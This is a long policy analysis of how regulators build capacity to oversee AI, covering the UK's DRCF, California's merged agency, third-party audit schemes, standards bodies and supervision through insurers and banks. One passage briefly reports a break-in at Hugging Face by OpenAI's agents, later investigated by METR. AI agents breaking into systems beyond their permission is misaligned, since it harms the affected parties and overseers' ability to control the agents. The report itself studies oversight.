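Sharing reports saves less work if every state still reads them closely. If forty states rely on New York's reading, they save a lot of work but also repeat its mistakes. They might assume that New York had read a report carefully when its reviewers had only skimmed it. New York could prevent this by marking each report with the kind of review it received.

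### Britain's forum and the hub it never built

British regulators have shared knowledge about AI for years through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body made up of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom. In June 2026 the DRCF (2026) described six sessions it had held over the previous year, in which staff compared how they used AI in their own work. They discussed how to write instructions for AI models, catch invented answers, detect manipulative web design and judge whether a tool was good enough to use.

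This is useful, but most of it is about using AI rather than supervising the companies that make it. The best result the forum reports is mainly the work of one member, the CMA, which built an AI agent that goes through websites as a customer would and looks for tricks such as fees that appear only at checkout. With the agent's help, the CMA opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred others. The other members can learn from the tool, but the forum doesn't show that its sessions helped the CMA build it. The forum also says sharing lessons saves resources, but gives no figure.

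The members have done some substantive work together, though none of it is a joint investigation of a frontier developer. In 2023 the CMA and the ICO published a paper on web design that undermines people's choices and privacy. The Financial Conduct Authority and the ICO are planning a statutory code, which should save banks from having to reconcile two sets of advice.

The forum leaves out most of the regulators that need help. Ofcom, which has dozens of AI specialists, is a member, but the energy, medicines and equality regulators are not. The forum also doesn't provide its members with shared staff, so a regulator that joined would get advice and contacts but no engineers.

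*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, which the government commissioned from The Alan Turing Institute, described this problem in 2022. In interviews, staff at regulators of different sizes said they valued the existing forums, but that the forums covered only part of the field and lacked secure funding. Many regulators were at an early stage with AI and had trouble hiring and keeping people who understood it.

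The institute proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, based at an independent research institution. The hub would train regulators' staff, build shared tools, look for gaps between regulators' powers and help them share specialists. Regulators would have strong incentives to join but would not be required to, and the government would help pay for the hub.

The hub doesn't appear to have been built. In 2024 the government took a different approach, announcing £10 million to help regulators develop their own AI skills and tools. The equality regulator was still short of capacity in 2026.

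A small shared pool of engineers would not have cost much. Ten engineers at £100,000 each would cost £1 million a year, which is almost 6% of the equality regulator's budget but only about £77,000 per regulator if the thirteen with a role in AI split the bill equally. The harder problem is deciding whose work comes first. If the medicines regulator and the equality regulator need the engineers at the same time, one has to wait, whereas a regulator with its own staff doesn't have to compete with other regulators for their time. Ofcom would probably lend more expertise than it borrowed, so it would have little reason to join unless the government paid it to.

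### California's merged agency

California has placed dozens of boards, bureaus and departments in a new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which opened on 1 July 2026 under Rohit Chopra, former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. PYMNTS's *California Launches New Business and Consumer Agency to Target Harmful Market Practices* (2026) describes it as a reorganisation rather than a new regulator. The agency coordinates the boards, which still enforce their own laws in fields from health care to real estate.

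A single agency is fairly well suited to overseeing general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT can advise the same person on a rash, a mortgage and a leaking roof. Three separate boards might each decide that the problem was too small or too difficult to pursue, but one agency can look at all three answers together. California's agency also oversees many of the boards that enforce AB 489, the state's ban on AI systems that pose as licensed clinicians, so it has clearer law to use than Pennsylvania had against Character.AI.

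In August the agency said it would examine whether businesses were using new technology to provide medical or other professional services without a licence. On 16 November, at an event in New York, Chopra said that licensing rules still apply when a company uses AI and that "there is no AI exception". According to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*, which relies on a Reuters report, the agency was considering going to court, but Reuters named no company or specific violation.

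Chopra is right that using software doesn't exempt a company from a licensing law. But defending ChatGPT doesn't require arguing for an AI exception. OpenAI could accept everything Chopra said and still maintain that answering a question about ibuprofen isn't practicing medicine. Until the agency brings a case, his statement is a warning, though one he could carry out.

The merger doesn't cover every profession. The State Bar of California and the insurance commissioner remain separate, so Chopra can coordinate with them but not direct them. It may therefore still be unclear which agency is responsible for a chatbot that drafts a will or explains an insurance claim.

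A merger could help boards of practitioners stay exempt from antitrust law, because an agency official outside the profession could provide the active supervision that the exemption requires. The official would need the power to veto the boards' decisions, so coordination alone isn't enough.

In return, merged boards give up some independence, so whether they act depends more on who is secretary. A governor who wants to please AI companies can discourage one secretary more easily than dozens of separate boards, but a determined secretary can also push a reluctant board to act.

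### Ten boards and one bill

Pooling can save everyone money and still fail because each member would rather let the others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose ten medical boards want to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice on doses in Spanish than in English. A proper test costs $500,000, and the published results would be worth $100,000 to each board, so no board would fund it alone. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $50,000 and comes out $50,000 ahead. But because the results are published, a board could also read them without paying.

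| Boards that pay | Cost to each | Net gain for a board that pays | Net gain for a board that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No such board |
| 8 | $62,500 | $37,500 | $100,000 |
| 6 | $83,000 | $17,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $125,000 | –$25,000 | $100,000 |

A board that expects the other nine to pay can double its gain from $50,000 to $100,000 by dropping out. If too many boards do this, the test doesn't happen and none of them gains anything. The test can still go ahead if a few boards don't pay. When only six are paying, each has some reason to stay, because if one left, the other five would gain nothing and might cancel the test. But every board would prefer to be one of the four that pay nothing, so they can spend years waiting for others to agree to pay.

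The boards could agree that nobody pays unless at least eight sign up. If exactly eight do, none of them can leave without losing the test. They could also withhold the results from boards that don't pay, but this would leave patients in those states less safe. It also wouldn't work for a court ruling, which any board can cite.

Attorneys general pool their efforts more readily than licensing boards do, partly because they gain more from taking part. A state that sues OpenAI can win penalties for itself, and its attorney general can campaign on the result. A state that stays out may benefit from any changes to ChatGPT but can't count on a share of the money. A medical board that wins an order against a chatbot company gets little money, and other boards can use the precedent too.

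An outside payer can remove the free-rider problem. The Federation of State Medical Boards could run the test once and pay for it from a common budget, and insurance commissioners already share some of their work through a national association. New York has gone further by charging frontier developers for the cost of its office. If it passes their reports to Ohio, Ohio benefits without paying, but New York's taxpayers lose almost nothing. The developers might object to paying for extra work that serves other states, and New York would then have to show that the cost was part of administering its own law.

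## Delegating checks to auditors and standards bodies

If ten medical boards can't agree on how to split the cost of a $500,000 chatbot test, they might prefer to make the developer pay. With the right statute, a regulator can require a company to buy the test from an outside firm and hand over the result. Delegation means that auditors, certifiers or standards bodies do the checking while the regulator keeps final responsibility. It costs the public very little and brings in skills the regulator can't afford to hire. But it lets other people decide how hard the test is, who carries it out and how much of the result the regulator sees.

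### How a regulator loses control of a check

Suppose a state requires an audit of whether a chatbot gives worse advice on medicine doses in Spanish than in English, but leaves the details to the auditor. The auditor will probably work with the developer, which knows the product best, to decide which medicines to ask about and how big a gap counts as a failure. If they choose two hundred questions about common painkillers, which the model answers well in both languages, the report will be accurate but won't show the regulator whether the Spanish advice is worse for other medicines.

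Being paid by the developer can also lead an auditor to write a dishonest report. Suppose an audit costs $300,000 and the auditor hopes for five more from the same developer. A failing report would put $1.5 million of future work at risk. If a false pass would cost the auditor $2 million in penalties and lost clients, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected cost of lying is only $200,000. An auditor that cares only about money will lie unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. If the state assigned the auditors, the developer couldn't take away the other five audits, and even a 10% chance of discovery would make lying unprofitable.

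The audit results then have to reach the regulator. If the developer only has to send a short summary of the auditor's report, the regulator can't follow up on findings the summary leaves out. Even with the full report, the regulator needs someone on staff who can recognise a bad audit, and the power to punish the auditor responsible.

| Scheme | Who writes the test | Who picks and pays the checker | Who sees the full result | Who can punish a false one |
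|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits before reform | The state pollution board | The factory | The board | The board |
| California's chatbot audits | The legislature in outline, the auditor in detail | The chatbot company | The company, and the attorney general "for cause" | A state agency can strike off the auditor |
| New York City's hiring audits | The city | Usually the employer or its software supplier | The employer; the public gets a summary | The city can fine the employer, not the auditor |
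| Boeing's 737 MAX | The federal aviation regulator | Boeing, whose own employees did much of the checking | Boeing, and the regulator for the parts it kept | The regulator |

### Auditors who don't work for the factory

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution board and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

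The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent institutions then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, often at the same chimney. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

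Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements suggested that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully where the factory wasn't their customer, so the problem wasn't just a few dishonest firms.

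The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The effect was modest, but the researchers achieved it without changing the pollution limits or the penalties. It probably depended on the board's existing powers, which included closing a factory. A medical board that received an equally honest audit of ChatGPT would have no comparable power.

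The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. A legislature that adopted only the central payment might see a smaller improvement.

The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI quite well, since auditors in any industry want repeat business. A test of dosing advice is also easy to repeat, as long as the company keeps the same version of the model available. But there is no agreed numerical limit for judging whether a developer's safeguards against bioweapons are good enough, so two honest auditors could disagree. Gujarat also had many audit firms to assign. Random assignment wouldn't achieve much if only three firms could assess a frontier model and all three had worked for OpenAI.

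Serious checks of frontier models are also expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the break-in. This doesn't mean METR's findings were biased, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that it shouldn't charge its own investigator. But a central pool of funding would have to cover costs this large before an evaluator could do without free access from the developer.

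### California's audits of chatbots and developers

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, as the only American law requiring independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. The first audits are due by January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that, and then every two years. Until 2032 the duty applies only to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, which would exempt a company like Character.AI. The law would apply first to the richest companies if their general assistants count as companion chatbots, which OpenAI could well dispute.

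GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to "ensure the performance" of the audit, so in practice they choose and pay the auditor. The auditor can see the documents it reasonably needs, but the company can require it to read them on the premises and restrict its note-taking. The company then sends the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the company can first black out trade secrets.

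This puts the attorney general in an awkward position, because the full report is the most likely source of a cause for suspicion. Complaints from parents could give cause for suspicion instead, and the attorney general must set up a way to receive them by 2028. The penalty for a negligent violation is $5,000 per affected child, so a fault that affected 100,000 children could lead to $500 million in penalties.

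An earlier version of the bill gave the government more control over audits. A bill analysis from the California Legislature describes yearly audits under rules written by the attorney general, who would have received every report and could have shared them with qualified researchers. A business coalition objected in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that there were too few AI auditors, that audits could expose business secrets, and that the attorney general would get too much rulemaking power. The shortage of auditors was a good reason to start audits late, as the final law does, but a weaker reason to keep the finished reports from the attorney general.

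#### Rules for the auditors

The legislature wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section. One requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but it applies only if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, isn't in effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom has signed AB 1405, so the version without the perjury clause will almost certainly apply.

AB 1405 relies on registration instead. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI laws. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, which can remove the auditor from its registry and refer the case to the attorney general. According to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a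 job during the audit. An auditor might therefore finish a favourable report in June and join the company in July, unless the agency found that the prospect of the job had compromised the audit.

The dates may also leave a gap. A company that gets its first child safety audit in 2028 could apparently use an unregistered auditor, who wouldn't be subject to AB 1405's independence rules.

#### From voluntary to compulsory checks

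A third Californian law, SB 813, covers AI safety more broadly but imposes no duties on those who develop or use a model. It tells the Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but no company has to hire one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and may charge the company it assesses market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from the model, a court can consider the audit but doesn't have to accept its findings.

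Here too, the state gave up some control over the standards. An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The agency will now mostly judge standards that others have written. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies, will help it do so. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts Connecticut and Virginia as the other states with laws of this kind.

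On 18 September, nine days after Newsom signed SB 813, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked the agency for advice on requiring large frontier developers to host verification organisations in their labs for periodic audits. It also asked for advice on independent checks of developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and on a "kill switch" that a verification organisation would keep testing. The order doesn't require any audits, but it brings forward the agency's deadlines to May 2027 for the rules on verification organisations and December 2027 for the auditor registry.

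The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than SB 813 on who should write the test. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and that officials be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. All three need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so their adoption depends on the next governor, who could also cancel the order and its earlier deadlines.

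New York has moved away from mandatory audits. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted report and submit it to the state. That version also entitled state officials to see the developers' unredacted safety documents. The duties that DWT lists for the final Act don't include an audit. Developers must instead describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Illinois kept an audit requirement in its frontier law.

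### Licensing private verifiers

The idea behind verification organisations predates these laws. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. Hadfield is one of the four experts who advised California on the November recommendations, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

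Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, argues for a voluntary version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, in which companies would opt in to get a trusted mark of quality and more legal certainty. Fathom reports that a bipartisan House draft released in June would have the federal centre CAISI license verification organisations to provide continuing oversight of frontier models for catastrophic risk. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill text dated July, also includes verification organisations.

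Competition between verifiers could improve their methods, but it could also make them more lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could choose which agency rated them, and agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A developer choosing among five licensed verifiers could likewise pick the most lenient. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government monitor the verifiers and withdraw licences from bad ones. That could work, but the government would still need engineers who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

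A market for private assessments may not be necessary, because there are so few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The cost would be manageable at that scale. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, CAISI's budget, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts at $15 million, would more than quadruple.

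Government testing can also fail if the tester runs out of time. The institute was commenting on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but would let the developer release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. CAISI couldn't block a release even if it finished on time. Under such a rule, a developer could benefit from the tester being short of staff, without having to influence the result.

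*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. If a law requires an audit without specifying the level, the audit could verify very little. The paper also finds that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are standard in older industries.

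### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried compulsory audits of algorithms. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), from the New York City Public Advocate, calls the city's Local Law 144 of 2021 a "first-in-the-nation" law on automated hiring tools. Under rules the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

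If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can lawfully publish a very low ratio and keep using the software. A rejected candidate might, however, use the ratio in a discrimination case.

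For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer can decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters have the final say. An outsider can't tell an employer that reached this conclusion honestly from one that uses the software for everything and ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all of the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse scores had stronger reasons to decide that the law didn't apply to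 them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly waited for complaints, although it could have asked the employers directly. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so few know to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls didn't reach the right department.

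The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32. These violations weren't proven, but a gap that large suggests the department either lacked the skills to check or didn't look very hard. The fines may not have helped, since a first violation carries at most $500 and a large employer could easily spend more than that on a lawyer's opinion that it needs no audit.

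These employers are deployers that mostly buy their software, so the case offers little direct evidence about frontier developers. It is more useful as a warning about California's chatbot audits, where companies will also make the first decision on whether the law covers their products, and nothing obliges the attorney general to look for those that decide wrongly. But California will be dealing with far fewer companies, all of them well known, so the attorney general's staff should notice if OpenAI or Meta doesn't send a summary.

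### Boeing and the checker on the payroll

Delegation went further at Boeing, where the company's own employees did the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and fewer than 50 people in the responsible FAA office oversaw them.

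The aircraft had a new software system, MCAS, that could push its nose down without the pilots' input. Boeing first told the FAA that the system would move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the system work at low speeds, but several FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

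The FAA delegated more of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it initially delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a survey that year, 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated powers said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who fill these roles and by protecting them from interference.

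Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became very safe, and it could never have hired enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft itself. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Such deception is much easier when the regulator depends on the company to explain its designs.

Frontier AI developers do most of their own safety testing with even less supervision than Boeing had. Their testers don't act for a regulator or owe one any special duty of candour. The late change to MCAS is an especially close parallel because developers modify their models all the time. California's SB 1119 requires a new child safety audit before a substantial modification only if the company's own risk assessment shows an increased risk. A company that underestimates the effect of an update, as Boeing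 did with MCAS, wouldn't have to get a new audit.

### The small institutions that write the standards

Auditors need standards to audit against, and legislators often leave the writing of these to standards bodies. The frontier AI laws in California and New York, for instance, require large developers to explain how they use national and international standards. The bodies that write these standards share many of the weaknesses of a medical board.

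CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards. NIST's budget is more than $1 billion, but Congress spreads it thinly. In 2023 a National Academies committee found that over 60% of NIST's research buildings didn't meet federal standards for acceptable condition, and that leaks and power cuts had damaged experiments. CAISI has $15 million, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in over eleven days. Third Way considers $15 million too little to assess models systematically.

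Committees of volunteers write formal international standards. At the main international committee on AI, SC 42, each participating country has one vote and sends experts through its national standards body. The experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel over several years. Microsoft can easily spare an engineer for two days a week, but a patients' charity with six employees would have to give up a substantial part of its other work to do the same.

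In Europe, a joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, while 9%, or about 13 people, came from civil society. Company engineers often know most about how the systems work, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. But they also have an interest in tests that their employers can pass cheaply, and 13 people can't attend every drafting meeting to argue for harder ones.

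#### Late standards and the EU AI Act

A weak standards body can delay a law as well as soften it. Under the EU AI Act, companies that make high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. For most high-risk uses, the company can then certify its own product without an outside auditor, so the wording of the standard matters even more.

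In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish the work by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first of the main standards, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, giving the missing standards as a main reason. The amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the original start date. It moved the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

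The missing standards were only one cause of the delay. Large European companies had lobbied for a pause, the US government was criticising the EU's technology rules, and several member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. But the missing standards gave everyone who wanted a delay a respectable argument for it. There is no good evidence that companies on the committee deliberately slowed the work. Volunteers who have to reach consensus on a subject this new could easily be two years late without any obstruction.

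If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption. The Commission proposed a delay instead. For general-purpose models, including those of frontier developers, the EU didn't wait for the standards committees. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted a voluntary code of practice in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants. They published it in July 2025, three weeks before developers' duties began. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

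## Reaching developers through the regulated firms that buy AI

A regulator with no power over an AI developer can influence it indirectly through the firms the regulator licenses. An insurer, for example, can't ignore the commissioner who licenses it, whereas a developer can refuse to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did in Europe. The regulator tells its licensees that they may use only AI that meets certain conditions, such as regular testing for bias or advance notice of updates. The licensees then have to get those terms by contract from their software suppliers, who have to get them from the developer. If enough licensees need the same terms, a developer that wants their business has a reason to offer them.

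Any body that licenses firms or professionals could try this approach. A medical board could let doctors use only AI tools whose makers keep records the board can audit. Financial regulators have gone furthest, probably because they already examine how banks and insurers manage their suppliers. But the method works only if a licensee is involved, so it doesn't help someone who asks ChatGPT directly which pension to choose.

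### What insurance commissioners ask of insurers

American insurance commissioners work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model documents for states to adopt. In a December 2023 bulletin, it told insurers that the laws against unfair discrimination and unfair claims handling apply to decisions they make with AI, and that they should have a written programme for managing the risks. The bulletin also said that insurers that buy AI should check the supplier and, where possible, sign a contract that gives them audit rights and requires the supplier to cooperate with regulators. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

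The bulletin is only an official reading of existing law, and an insurer without audit rights can say that its supplier wouldn't grant them. In 2025 the commissioners asked for views on a model law to follow the bulletin (Mondaq, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2025). They have also been writing questions that examiners can use to check what insurers actually do.

Using the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, an examiner can first ask how many AI systems an insurer uses in each part of its business, from marketing to claims. Further questionnaires cover the insurer's controls, its high-risk models and the sources of two dozen kinds of data, including aerial photographs and voice analysis. In the August 2026 draft (NAIC, 2026), examiners ask who built each high-risk model, whether the insurer can modify it, when it was last tested, and how the insurer tests AI from outside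 vendors. Examiners can back these questions with their legal power to demand information, and an insurer that had ignored the bulletin would struggle to answer them.

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began the NAIC's AI evaluation pilot in March 2026. Hilton (2025) had reported in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, expected ten insurers to take part and that trade groups were already criticising the project heavily. Some states added the pilot's questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

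The commissioners have so far published changes to the questionnaire but no findings about the insurers. After feedback from the pilot, they defined terms such as "AI model" and "materiality" more fully, and added an explicit request for a list of the insurer's models and a question about how it monitors vendors' AI. They planned to adopt a final version at their autumn meeting. In November, California's insurance department separately asked insurers for information about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

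### One question on its way to a developer

Suppose a home insurer in Wisconsin, one of the pilot states, uses a software supplier's tool that reads inspection reports and recommends which houses to insure. The tool runs on a frontier model. An examiner notices that the insurer has been turning down far more houses in parts of Milwaukee since May, and she wants to know what changed.

She might not have found the tool in the first place. Examiners can leave out any part of the questionnaire, and the insurer sets the criteria for which models are high-risk. If it rated the tool low-risk because an employee approves every decision, the detailed questions might not cover it.

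When a commissioner asks an insurer about an AI tool, the insurer has to answer, but its records may show only that it changed nothing. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the commissioners in August that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer does nothing. He also said that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other safeguards, because they depend on the vendor's contract. An insurer whose contract lacks these terms can only ask the vendor for help.

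The supplier may know that it switched to a newer version of the frontier model in May. It might still refuse to hand over the details, because they could reach a competitor through the insurer or become public under a state's open records law.

If the supplier wants to help, it can ask the developer how the new version differs from the old one. But the developer has no contract with the insurer, has no obligation to Wisconsin's commissioner, and serves the supplier on standard terms as one of many customers, so it might only send a link to the report it published when it released the model. Even a helpful developer may not know the answer, since it has probably never tested the model on inspection reports from Milwaukee. The supplier could learn more by running the same reports through both versions, if the developer still offers the old one.

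The examiner may therefore find out that the model changed, but not why it now rejects more houses. She can still take action against the insurer if the pattern of rejections breaks the law on unfair discrimination. That would give the insurer a strong reason to drop the tool or demand a better contract. But the insurer buys from the developer's customer, not from the developer, so the developer would risk losing only indirect business.

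### New York's notice to banks and insurers

New York's Department of Financial Services, which contains the state's office for frontier AI, has used its power over licensees to deal with a different risk, that of criminals using AI to attack them. In May 2026 it warned that certain frontier models could find security flaws, and ways to exploit them, at unprecedented speed. In September it told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models is a market development that can require them to update their cybersecurity risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A bank can face this risk even if it buys no AI.

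Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the May letters created no new legal requirements but previewed what examiners would expect. Firms have reason to follow them because the department has a binding cybersecurity regulation and a reputation for following guidance with targeted enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) adds that suppliers outside the regulation may take on duties through their contracts with regulated firms.

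The developer whose release causes this work doesn't have to do any of it. If developers released thirty frontier models a year, as in the earlier example of New York's office, a bank that reassessed its risks after every release would do so about every twelve days. A sensible bank would reassess only after important releases, but it would have to identify them mainly from what developers publish. Once developers start sending the department their risk summaries, it should be able to judge this better than any bank. It could then tell banks which releases matter, as long as it kept the confidential details to itself.

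### Whether licensees have enough leverage

The indirect method assumes that licensees are important customers for the developer, that they can bargain with it, and that the developer would rather accept their terms than lose their business.

There are enough financial firms to make them worth having as customers, and most of those in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models. But a single regulator may supervise too few of them to influence a developer. Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year from American insurers, half of it profit, and meeting the commissioners' terms would cost it $30 million a year. A state with 3% of the market would account for only $6 million of that profit, so the developer would rather lose the state than comply. If states with half the market demanded the same terms, $100 million of profit would be at stake and the developer would probably agree. The commissioners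 therefore need to act together, because a condition that only one state imposes may do little except deprive its insurers of the model.

#### Bargaining with a frontier developer

An ordinary insurer can't persuade a frontier developer to rewrite its contract. A law requiring a particular clause gives the insurer more leverage, because it can tell the developer that it isn't allowed to sign without one. The developer also can't avoid the clause by selling to another insurer in the same state.

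This approach should work best for contract terms that developers can easily meet. OpenAI already promises not to train its models on business customers' data by default, and notice of updates would also be fairly easy to provide. Access to training data or unpublished safety tests would be much harder to get. A developer might instead offer every customer the same report from an auditor it chose and paid, which would bring back the problems of delegation.

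The commissioners have heard conflicting evidence about insurers' bargaining power. In NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, said that insurers don't see outside suppliers' data sets or the details of their models. A trade group for mutual insurers replied that its members hadn't reported trouble getting information from suppliers. Both could be right if insurers rarely ask for more than suppliers usually give them. The discussion was mainly about specialist suppliers to the insurance industry, and an insurer would presumably find it harder to bargain with OpenAI.

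#### Refusing the terms

A developer is unlikely to abandon finance. OpenAI soon brought ChatGPT back to Italy after the 2023 ban, although it risked losing a whole country's users there, not just one industry. It would make more sense to refuse the new terms and wait to see whether the regulator really forbids insurers to use the model.

The regulator would find it hard to impose a ban. An insurer that had built its claims department around the model would suffer long before the developer noticed the lost revenue. The insurer would ask the commissioner for more time, which would give the developer a local ally. This raises the expected retaliation, R, in the enforcement calculation even if the developer does nothing. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association has already argued that insurers shouldn't lose valuable tools because a vendor chooses not to disclose proprietary information.

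A regulator can make its threat more believable by applying the condition only to new contracts and renewals at first, and by requiring insurers to have a fallback. Some insurers might respond by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. They could then keep the same version indefinitely and test it at any time, but would have no supplier to ask when something went wrong.

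### Who should answer for the model

The main objection to the indirect method is that it puts the burden on the party least able to inspect the model. A small mutual insurer with forty employees might have to vouch for a system whose training data it has never seen and whose developer won't answer its questions. It would probably hire a consultant to fill in the form. A large insurer could spread the same cost over millions of policies, so the rule might also give large insurers an advantage over small ones.

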